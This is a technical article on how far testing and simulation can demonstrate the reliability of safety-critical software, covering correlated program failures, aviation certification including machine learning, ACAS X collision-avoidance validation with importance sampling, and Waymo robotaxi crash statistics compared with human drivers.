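Hardware units in separate boxes with separate power supplies plausibly fail independently, but different programmers can make the same mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 programs written to do the same job each processed a million inputs. On average, a program failed on 0.07% of them. Several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

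Programs can fail together even if their programmers never influence each other, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on 7% of the hard ones and on nothing else. Each program then fails on 0.07% of all inputs, the average in the experiment. Any two programs fail together on 1% × 7% × 7% of inputs, or about 49 in a million. If their failures were independent, the figure would be 0.49 in a million. A vote among three such programs therefore fails five times less often than a single program, rather than nearly 500 times less often.

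A fivefold gain is still worth having, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's *Modelling software design diversity* finds clear evidence that separately written versions bring some improvement, but the amount is hard to prove. The system fails at least as often as any two of its programs fail together, so showing that the system is ultrareliable means showing that joint failures are equally rare, which requires the same life test as before.

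Butler and Finelli show how a long test could mislead. Suppose each program fails once in 10⁵ hours, and two of them fail together once in 10⁷ hours. A tester who ran the system for a hundred years would have a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. The tester would naturally conclude that the programs fail independently and calculate a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, when the true rate would be over 300 times higher.

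### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how long a program with a clean record is likely to keep it. Let λ be the program's unknown failure rate per hour. A program with rate λ survives *t* hours with probability e^(−λt). Suppose the tester knows almost nothing about λ beforehand and treats all values as equally plausible. After *t* hours without a failure, Bayes' rule reweights each value by its chance of producing that clean record, so λ has the probability density t · e^(−λt). The chance of surviving another *s* hours is the average of e^(−λs) over this density:

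∫ e^(−λs) · t · e^(−λt) dλ = t / (t + s), with λ running from 0 to infinity

If *s* equals *t*, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of getting through the next 1,000. To raise that chance to 99%, the tester needs 99,000 failure-free hours. For a ten-hour mission with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, the tester needs 10¹⁰ hours, the same as in the life test.

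"Almost nothing" can be expressed mathematically in more than one way. Another standard starting assumption, which favours low failure rates, gives 71% instead of 50%. It also halves the time needed for the ten-hour mission, from a million years to half a million, which is still far too long.

Useful knowledge from before the test can reduce the testing needed by much more, and developers of driverless cars use it to argue for fewer test miles. For flight software, though, the assessor has to be extremely confident before the test begins and has to justify that confidence.

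### Targets that a test can reach

Testing can still support more modest claims about software. Littlewood gives the example of the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. It is called on only when something goes wrong in the plant, so its reliability is measured by the probability of failure per demand. Showing that this probability is below 10⁻³ with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, and showing that it is below 10⁻⁴ takes about 46,000. Engineers ran a test of the larger size on the software after the plant was licensed.

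At the licensing stage, the experts had other evidence, including an analysis of the code and intensive tests that did not match the mix of demands in real operation. They agreed that this evidence supported 10⁻³ but not the original target of 10⁻⁴. A reassessment of the whole plant's safety showed that 10⁻³ was enough.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers should measure software reliability whenever they can, because a made-up figure distorts decisions elsewhere. For example, a system might fail if part C fails, or if the software and its mechanical backup both fail, where C has a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ and the backup 10⁻². If the engineers enter an absurdly low rate for the software, such as 10⁻³¹, C looks like the only part worth improving. If they can justify only 10⁻² for the software, the software and its backup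 fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times as often as C.

Ashmore's test setup ran 320 cases per second on each processor core. At that speed, one core would need about four hours to complete the 4.61 million tests required to claim a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ with 99% confidence. But for real-time software whose failure target is set per hour, Ashmore gives the equivalent as 4.61 million hours of testing, which he describes as "stretching the bounds of plausibility".

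Cheaper computers have moved that boundary. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that testers can now simulate very long tests on emulators, programs that imitate the flight hardware. Ten thousand emulators, each running a hundred times faster than real time, would cover 10¹⁰ hours in about 14 months. The tester would then have to trust both the emulator and the *oracle*, the program that decides whether each output is correct. If the oracle misses one kind of wrong output, more hours of testing will not reveal it. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed limit such as 10⁻⁴ on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its developer can afford.

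### Software that may be perfect

Unlike hardware, a simple enough program might contain no faults. Littlewood and Strigini regard good development practice and formal proof as evidence for this possibility. Such evidence is little help in estimating how often a faulty program would fail.

If an assessor is 90% sure that a program is perfect, and it then runs for *t* hours without failing, the worst case for the next *t* hours is roughly that a faulty program has an even chance of surviving each period. The chance that the program is faulty, survives the first period and fails in the second is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. The chance that it survives the first period is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Given that it survived the first period, its chance of failing in the second is therefore 0.025 / 0.95, or about 2.6%. The program has at least a 97% chance of surviving as long again, up from 50%.

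This is a large gain for an operator who wants to know whether the program will last. It is less useful for the strictest targets, because showing a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over the next ten hours would still take roughly 400 million failure-free hours.

Littlewood gets further by combining two systems. At Sizewell B, a much simpler hard-wired system backs up the main protection system and its 100,000 lines of code. Assume pessimistically that, if the backup has any flaw, it fails every time the main system does. Assume too that a flaw in the backup does not make the main system more likely to fail. Then

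probability that both fail ≤ P(main system fails) × P(backup is imperfect)

With 10⁻⁴ for the main system and 10⁻² for the backup, the result is 10⁻⁶ per demand, a hundred times better than a test of the main system alone could show.

The second assumption is easier to believe than independence between two faulty programs, because a hard input cannot change whether the backup contains a flaw. The weak point is the 10⁻² figure. An assessor relying on experience alone would need about 300 comparable systems that people had judged perfect and that had never turned out to be flawed. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects such records, or even tracks how often a "proved" property later turns out to be false.

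### How aviation certifies software

For software, aviation regulators accept evidence about the development process in place of a measured failure rate. The main standard is DO-178, which the industry body RTCA publishes and the European body EUROCAE issues as ED-12. It grades software by how serious the effects of a failure could be, from level A (catastrophic) to level D (minor) and level E (none). Stricter levels require more reviews, more thorough tests and more independent checking. In the 1992 edition, DO-178B, RTCA said it had examined methods for estimating the probability of remaining errors and did not trust their results enough to set numerical requirements.

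Littlewood accepts that good practice is necessary but finds no evidence that it is sufficient for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Even if a process were well documented, an assessor would learn only the average reliability of its products. Aircraft certifiers have long known about this gap. According to *Design for Validation*, the British Civil Aviation Authority's head of avionics admitted that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

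The best argument for the approach is the safety record of the aircraft. Littlewood agrees that service experience has vindicated the safety claims made for recent airliners, but cites the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket as a case where equally competent engineers were wrong. A good record also can't be established until millions of passengers have flown on the aircraft and borne the risk.

### When nobody wrote the design

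Under DO-178, the developer traces each part of the code to a written requirement, tests it and checks that the tests have exercised all the code. This doesn't work for a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from data. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of a draft standard for machine learning in aviation, describes the low-level design of such a model as "not directly traceable to functional needs". Checking coverage doesn't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test can achieve 100% coverage.

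The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with what it calls *learning assurance*. The developer documents where the data came from and whether it covers the intended conditions. The developer then tests the trained model on separate data, estimates how much worse it will do on new inputs, and must show that it behaves the same once it runs on the aircraft's computer. Learning assurance traces the model back to its data and training because nobody can trace its individual parameters to requirements.

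For now, EASA excludes machine learning from levels A and B and accepts only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment. The draft standard has the same restrictions. A joint committee of SAE International (a US-based standards body) and EUROCAE has worked on it since 2019. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026.

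The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual products. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its agreement with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins supplied details of the training data, the conditions in which the network should work and its test results. The function is level D, and the pilot can ignore the advice.

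The FAA also worries that the draft standard concentrates on the development process and covers the finished model too little. The agency expects developers to set requirements for properties such as the model's expected error and the statistical confidence in its output, and then to show that the deployed system meets them. This reintroduces the measurement that was abandoned in DO-178B.

Such measurement may be feasible at the levels now open to machine learning. Failures of the severity that level C covers are allowed up to once in 100,000 flight hours. By the zero-failure bound, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, or four months on a hundred simulators. The committee set the limit at level C as a precaution against a new technology, but the limit also excludes machine learning from uses whose targets would take a million years to test.

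European rules are still being prepared. EASA's first proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency had not yet published its responses to comments. EASA's separate technical guidance is still a draft. In June, the agency extended it to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations with no person present.

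## Aircraft collision avoidance: simulation that regulators accepted

Aviation authorities have accepted the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), although no engineer wrote its individual decisions. In the last minute before a possible collision, it tells pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. It looks up this advice in a table of numbers that a computer produced by optimisation. Reading the table reveals little about its safety, so the developers tested it on millions of simulated encounters between aircraft.

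### A table computed backwards from the collision

The FAA developed ACAS X to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which airliners have carried since the 1990s. TCAS extends both aircraft's flight paths in straight lines and applies many hand-written rules. Changing those rules is slow. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that TCAS version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes.

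The developers of ACAS X assigned penalties to outcomes instead of writing rules. A near collision has a large penalty, while alerting the pilots or reversing earlier advice has a small one. They combined these penalties with a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and how long pilots take to respond. A computer then works backwards from the moment of the potential collision. At each step, it calculates the average penalty of what could happen next for every possible piece of advice in every state, and stores the result. In flight, the system estimates its state once a second and picks the advice with the lowest expected penalty.

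The table has an entry for every combination of variables, so it can't use many variables. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) lists five for vertical advice: the difference in altitude, the two climb rates, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. The optimisation may need 10 million states, but it takes only about ten minutes on a single processor thread, according to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012).

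The result is optimal only for the model the computer was given. The 2012 version's model left out approaches to parallel runways, where aircraft fly close together on purpose. In simulations of these approaches, ACAS X issued over a third more alerts than TCAS.

### From radar records to a risk ratio

Near collisions are too rare for testers to rely on recordings of real ones, so they use an *encounter model*, a statistical description of how aircraft behave when they come close to each other. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008), in *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System*, built the US model from nine months of data from more than 120 radars. The data covered 21 million flight hours by aircraft with individually assigned transponder codes and yielded 411,867 encounters. A US model from the 1980s had only 1,683, according to *A Comprehensive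 Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (2008), by the same four authors.

The model consists of two Bayesian networks, which are sets of linked probability tables. One network gives the starting conditions, such as altitude, speed, angle of approach and how far apart the aircraft will pass. The other gives the chance of each change in climb rate, turn rate and speed, given the aircraft's current state. Drawing from both produces new encounters with roughly the same statistics as the recorded ones.

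A simulator then flies each encounter with and without the collision avoidance system. A *near mid-air collision* occurs if the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Katz and colleagues put the chance that such an event is an actual collision at less than one in ten. The standard safety measure is the *risk ratio*:

risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it)

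Both probabilities are per encounter. A ratio of 5% means that one near collision happens with the system for every twenty that would have happened without it. The near collisions that happen with the system include *unresolved* ones, which would have happened anyway, and *induced* ones, which the system's advice caused.

The table below includes later results from Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, who reproduce figures from FAA studies.

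| Test | TCAS | ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2012) | 8.96% | 4.80% | 46% |
| Risk ratio, Holland and colleagues | 3.60% | 1.48% | 59% |
| Near collisions per million encounters, Lee and colleagues, 5,956,128 encounters | 218 | 174 | 20% |
| Near collisions per million encounters, Lee and colleagues, 75,173,906 encounters | 436 | 363 | 17% |

(The 2012 paper also gives an improvement of 54%, but that is the share of TCAS's risk that remains.)

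Results from different rows are not comparable. The risk ratio for TCAS is 8.96% in one paper and 3.60% in the next, which suggests that the test conditions differed. Katz and colleagues report that TCAS cuts the risk by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of 12%) if one aircraft has it, and about 62 (1.6%) if both have it and their pilots follow its advice. Two laboratories can therefore expect to agree only if they use the same encounter model, equipment and assumptions about pilots. Holland and colleagues tested both systems on identical encounters, with standard models of sensor noise and pilot response, so the results within their row are comparable.

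Chance explains very little of these differences. If every encounter in the smaller of the two FAA sets counted equally, ACAS X had about 1,040 near collisions, which gives a relative standard error of 3%. The estimate can be this precise because each run starts with two aircraft already close together. Kochenderfer and colleagues estimated that an encounter happens about once in 48 flight hours, so six million encounters represent nearly 300 million hours of flying. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report*, written for EASA, describes simulations equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours, three times the 10¹⁰ hours in Butler and Finelli's example, though the simulated hours are only as realistic as the model.

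### Importance sampling

Most encounters the model generates are harmless because the aircraft would pass far apart whatever the system did, so testers use importance sampling to concentrate on the dangerous ones.

Write *x* for the conditions of a run and p(x) for the operating distribution. Let f(x) be 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is

P = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx

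The tester draws from another distribution, the *proposal distribution* q(x). Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the integral unchanged:

P = ∫ f(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · q(x) dx

This is the average of f(x) · p(x)/q(x) when *x* comes from *q*. The tester can therefore estimate P from *n* runs as

P̂ = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that on average over many campaigns it equals P, as long as *q* gives a nonzero probability to every condition that can lead to failure. If the tester draws a condition a hundred times as often as it occurs, each failure under that condition counts as a hundredth of a failure.

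The choice of *q* does affect the spread of the estimates:

variance of P̂ = (1/n) · ( ∫ f(x) p(x)² / q(x) dx − P² )

The ideal proposal distribution is q(x) = f(x) p(x) / P, which contains only failures, in the proportions in which they occur. Every run then fails and has weight P, so the variance is zero and a single run gives the exact answer. Testers cannot use this distribution directly because its formula contains P, the unknown they are trying to find, but they can aim for a distribution close to it.

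Suppose a system fails whenever a standard normal variable exceeds 4.75, which has a probability of 1.02 × 10⁻⁶. With ordinary Monte Carlo simulation, a relative standard error of 10% takes about 98 million runs. Now let the tester draw from a normal distribution centred on 4.75, with the same spread. About half the draws are failures, and each has the weight

w(x) = exp(−4.75x + 4.75²/2)

This is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ at the threshold and falls quickly above it. The integral in the variance formula is 6.38 P². Subtracting P² leaves 5.38 P², so the relative standard error is √(5.38/*n*). A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires *n* = 538, a reduction by a factor of about 180,000.

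Kochenderfer and colleagues changed the distributions of only two variables, the horizontal and vertical distances at which the aircraft would pass each other. In their example, 95% of draws have a horizontal distance below 500 feet, and the average vertical distance is 500 feet. About 17% of the encounters would then be near collisions if nobody took action. Limiting the changes to two variables helps because altering many at once can make the weights extremely uneven.

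The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the system in the example also fails below −4.75. Its true failure probability is then twice as high, but draws centred on +4.75 would almost never reach the second region, so the tester would report half the true value with a misleadingly small standard error. A similar problem arises in collision avoidance. In Holland and colleagues' results, more than half of the near collisions with ACAS X were induced, meaning they would not have happened without the system. A tester who simulated only aircraft already heading for a near collision would miss all of these. Kochenderfer and colleagues therefore insist on simulating harmless encounters too.

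One precaution is to mix the proposal distribution with the original one. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw a share α of the runs from the dangerous region and the rest from the operating distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), which allows them to apply the empirical Bernstein inequality, the same tool that Weng and colleagues used for the G1. If V is the variance of the weighted results, then with confidence 1 − β

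P ≤ P̂ + √( 2V · ln(2/β) / n ) + 7 · ln(2/β) / ( 3(n − 1)(1 − α) )

This guarantee holds even if the tester has missed some dangerous regions, but it takes many runs. With an even mixture and 95% confidence, the last term alone is about 17/n, so showing that failures occur less than once in a million runs would take at least 17 million runs, compared with three million for the zero-failure test. If the tester knows that all failures lie above 4.75, a much smaller limit on the weights applies, and a few hundred runs are enough to show that P is below about two in a million. Almost all of the saving therefore comes from this knowledge, which the tester cannot confirm from the runs.

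### Searching for the likeliest failure

Developers also want to know how the remaining near collisions happen, so that they can fix them. Lee and colleagues use *adaptive stress testing*, in which a reinforcement learning program tries to make the system fail. At each step of an encounter, the program chooses the random seed that determines how the pilots fly. It receives a reward made up of three parts:

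- a bonus if the encounter ends in a near collision;
- a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft if it does not;
- the logarithm of the probability density of each step, so that likelier manoeuvres score higher.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely sequence that ends in failure gets the highest score. The program tries many sequences, favoring openings that have scored well. It doesn't need access to the system's internals, which was useful because the FAA supplied ACAS X to the team only as compiled software.

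Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters and found near collisions in 18. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, ordinary Monte Carlo simulation found no near collisions. Several failures involved aircraft that crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the aircraft told to climb was by then the lower one. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received conflicting messages and the same instruction, and none gained any vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

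The 18% is the share of encounters in which a program that was trying to cause a near collision succeeded, and the team had picked starting positions that were likely to lead to one. It is therefore not a failure rate, which is the total probability of all the sequences that end in failure, including those the search never tried. The probability densities of individual failures do not give that rate either. One failure has a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, but this number would change if the simulator measured speed in different units. Failures may still be possible in the other 82 encounters, where the search found none.

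The method can also compare two systems. Lee and colleagues searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not, then for the reverse. They found 28 failures specific to ACAS X and 39 specific to TCAS, using 2,700 starting positions for each search. These counts are consistent with the simulations that favour ACAS X, but the ratio of 28 to 39 is not a risk ratio, just as the 18% is not a failure rate.

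### Proofs and test flights

Formal verification covers the cases that sampling and searching might miss. Researchers applied two kinds to ACAS X. Probabilistic model checking extends model checking to systems that act partly at random. In hybrid systems theorem proving, researchers model the aircraft's motion with differential equations and the changing advice as discrete states, then try to prove that a safety property always holds. If the property does not hold, either method can produce a counterexample.

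A successful proof holds for the whole model, but Lee and colleagues point out that users of these methods often have to simplify the model or check only part of the system. Katz and colleagues describe a narrower use. Researchers compressed the ACAS X table into a neural network, and verification tools can check, for example, that the network always advises an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft are flying level and the other aircraft is below. These checks catch errors in the network but don't give a failure probability.

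The ACAS Xa team (Xa is the version for airliners) flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests and used the data to correct the simulation and find faults in the system. Even if these encounters had been random draws with no failures, the zero-failure bound would have shown only that the failure probability was below about 1.1%. Nine months of airline-style operations then led to changes in the alerts and in how the system tracks other aircraft.

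RTCA accepted ACAS X as a standard in September 2018. The standard includes the decision logic as computer code, so manufacturers do not each develop their own version. The FAA has since issued an order with instructions for manufacturers on building compliant equipment.

### Why this was affordable

Each simulated encounter lasts about a minute and treats the aircraft as little more than moving points. Kochenderfer and colleagues could run several million encounters in hours on a parallel computer, or in several days on a single fast machine. The simulator needs only a simple oracle, which checks two distances to determine whether a run has failed.

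The small number of variables made the table possible and gave testers an obvious way to choose a proposal distribution, but it did not change the number of ordinary runs needed.

Each version of ACAS X is also fixed, so one simulation campaign covers every aircraft that uses the same table and flies in similar traffic. During development, Holland and colleagues went through nine versions in fifteen months and reassessed each one, which was practical because the simulations needed little computing. Repeated testing also created a risk that the developers would tune the table to the peculiarities of their test encounters, so a separate European encounter model was a useful check.

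Another industry would find it hard to collect comparable radar data. Aviation authorities had recorded traffic for decades for other reasons, and the FAA paid to turn the recordings into encounter models. A company testing a new kind of machine usually has to gather such data itself.

### When the encounter model is wrong

The risk ratio depends on how often the encounter model produces each kind of manoeuvre. Suppose 2% of the near collisions that would happen without the system involve a sudden steep climb. The system fails to prevent 20% of these and 1% of the others, and it causes no new ones. Its risk ratio is 1.4%. If steep climbs make up 10% of the near collisions instead, the ratio rises to 2.9%, although the system has not changed. The estimate is most sensitive to unusual manoeuvres, for which the radar records contain the fewest examples.

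The original US model describes traffic in 2007 and 2008. Airspace Encounter Models' *Technical Documentation* lists a second version from May 2018, and the European model adds radar data from more than 12 million flight hours. These updates keep the models closer to current traffic, but they can only include aircraft that already fly.

Drones and air taxis are harder to model. Kochenderfer and colleagues warn that their data contained few or no unmanned aircraft, and that drones may turn and climb differently. Katz and colleagues say that developers have to rely on expert knowledge when data on a new type of aircraft are insufficient. For example, *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) uses a specially designed set of encounters for aircraft that hover.

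*Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023), a study of air taxis, assumes a risk ratio of 0.5% for ACAS X rather than simulating the system. That is about a third of the ratio that Holland and colleagues measured in simulations based on conventional aircraft.

Pilots and sensors add further uncertainty. Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, argues that validation studies have considered sensor errors and differences between pilots only to a limited extent. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, for instance, the sensors had no noise and every pilot followed the advice after a fixed delay. In 2002, however, two airliners with TCAS collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction instead of the system's conflicting advice.

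Operational use can reveal some of these problems. ACAS X and TCAS both broadcast a report whenever they tell a pilot to manoeuvre, and researchers use these reports to find unnecessary alerts. Collisions are too rare to confirm the simulated risk. In January 2025, a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, the first collision involving a passenger jet anywhere in nine years. Katz and colleagues say that TCAS worked as intended and see the accident as a reason to extend collision avoidance to helicopters. They put the current rate for jets at about one collision in 650 million flight hours, or one every nine years at today's traffic. At that rate, confirming a 20% improvement from collisions alone would take centuries.

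## Robotaxis: the miles needed and the miles driven

Cars kill people far more often than airliners collide, so driving alone might be enough to prove a driverless car safe. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles that would take. Google's test fleet had by then driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. The same project, now a company called Waymo, has since driven about 200 times as far with nobody at the wheel, so the calculation can now be checked against a real record.

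### Three claims and their price in miles

In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Call this rate *h*. The cheapest claim a developer could make is that its cars kill people no more often than that, after a test in which they kill nobody. The zero-failure bound applies, with miles in place of runs:

n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − h) = 275 million miles

Even a very good driver may be in a fatal crash over that distance. Kalra and Paddock therefore ask how far the cars must drive to measure their death rate to within a relative margin δ. With *x* deaths, the 95% margin is 1.96/√x of the estimate, and setting this equal to δ gives

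x = (1.96/δ)² and n = x/h

A margin of 20% takes 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles.

The third claim is that the cars are safer than people. Let λ be their true death rate. The tester wants 95% confidence, and also an 80% chance of reaching the right verdict if the cars really are that much safer. Statisticians call this chance the *power* of the test. The confidence contributes the 1.645 below, and the power the 0.842:

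n = λ · ( (1.645 + 0.842) / (h − λ) )²

For cars that kill 20% fewer people than human drivers do, the answer is 11 billion miles. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so the same claims about them take far less driving:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than the benchmark, no failures seen | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
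| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than humans, 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to reach the first figure for deaths and about 500 years to reach the last.

The 11-billion-mile requirement is so large mainly because the assumed improvement is small. Demonstrating a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. For cars that are 80% safer, the formula is unreliable because the expected number of deaths is below one, but an exact calculation gives a test of about 580 million miles with at most two deaths. Such cars would pass that test 87% of the time.

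### What Waymo has driven

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages. The intervals use the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent rare events, and assume the human rate is exact.

| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
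|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. The robotaxis had only three serious crashes, but even that small count is enough to show a clear difference from the about 58 that human drivers would have had.

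The count of three serious crashes may be too low, though. Waymo's figures for December 2025, after 171 million miles, already implied three. Waymo added none over the following six months, when human drivers would have had about 20 more. Its cars may have improved. But Waymo classifies a crash as serious only once it has obtained the police report, and marks it "unknown" until then, so some recent crashes may be missing.

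The figures for individual areas are less certain:

| Area | Million miles | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo / humans | Reduction (95% interval) | Serious crashes, Waymo / expected of humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 / 1.95 | 71% (62–78%) | 1 / 9.5 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 / 6.71 | 90% (87–93%) | 2 / 33 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 / 2.49 | 65% (55–74%) | 0 / 10 |
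| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 / 3.25 | 84% (71–92%) | 0 / 3.6 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 / 6.44 | 87% (74–95%) | 0 / 1.9 |

Waymo lists its reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta as 100%, meaning it had none. A driver with the same serious crash rate as local humans would have a 15% chance of also having none over the same distance.

### An independent count

Crash reports for automated vehicles are hard to compare with those for human drivers. Until June 2025, US federal rules required companies to report almost any contact, however slight, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Of 736 incidents involving several companies' automated vehicles, 159 met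 or might have met this test. Driverless Waymos accounted for 64 of these, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024.

That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% with an interval from 60% to 75%. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on only two crashes in roughly 560,000 miles. The interval for Austin runs from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so Waymo's true rate there could be far below or far above the human rate of 3.5.

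Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, although at least two of the three researchers agreed on each case or all three discussed it. They also counted every "maybe" against the cars. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that other companies do not publish enough mileage data for anyone to calculate their rates.

### Which human driver?

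For San Francisco, the two sources' figures differ more for human drivers than for Waymo. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71, more than five times as high. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported injury crashes, which raises its estimate by almost half. Much of the rest probably comes from Waymo giving more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier and more dangerous.

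Both choices are defensible. With these choices, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco is 90%, while the IIHS figures give 76%. Two laboratories that tested the same cars would therefore publish different results unless a standard specified how to calculate the human benchmark. Across all areas, leaving out the correction for unreported crashes would lower Waymo's reduction from 82% to 74%.

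A carelessly chosen benchmark distorts the comparison much more. Waymo's rate of 0.67 per million miles isn't comparable to Kalra and Paddock's national figure of 77 injuries per 100 million miles (0.77 per million), which would make Waymo look hardly better than human drivers. The national figure counts injured people and includes freeways and quiet country roads, while Waymo's counts vehicles in injury crashes. Even a national count of crashes would be the wrong unit. The average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles, and the denominator includes the miles driven by all of them, so counting each crash once makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

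The average human driver is also sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The website Driverless Future argues that nobody would tolerate such errors from software, so the average is the wrong standard. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare software either with how people drive or with how well they could drive. The second comparison is hard to make because nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Waymo cites insurance data that separate out newer cars, which have better safety equipment. In 25 million miles, it had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than recent models, so the age of the human fleet explains little of the difference.

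Empty cars explain some of the reduction in injury crashes. Nearly half of the Waymos in the IIHS sample had nobody aboard, so there were fewer people to hurt. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

None of these comparisons covers freeways or snow, which is rare in all five areas. Waymo matches its benchmark to location but not to time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

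The definition of a crash also leaves out some harm. In October 2025, a Waymo that was not cleared for freeway driving took a wrong turn onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). Waymo's comparison excludes freeways. It also excludes crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo, because police data leave out untouched vehicles too. This rule treats Waymos and human drivers alike, but it removes one of the clearest cases of a Waymo causing a crash.

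Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes that involved an injury or an airbag deployment. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Apart from the freeway crash, fault was mixed or unclear in only four. In an earlier batch of 45 crashes, the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened when a front wheel came off, according to Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*.

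### The fatal crashes

Waymo's cars have now driven almost exactly 275 million miles, the fewest that any of Kalra and Paddock's claims requires, but not without a death. On 19 January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.

On 14 September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Waymo said that another vehicle struck the motorcyclist less than a second later and drove off (Boing Boing, *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona*, 2025). Waymo reported to the federal regulator that its car was driving itself at 8 miles per hour (Platform Aeronaut, *NHTSA SGO crash report*).

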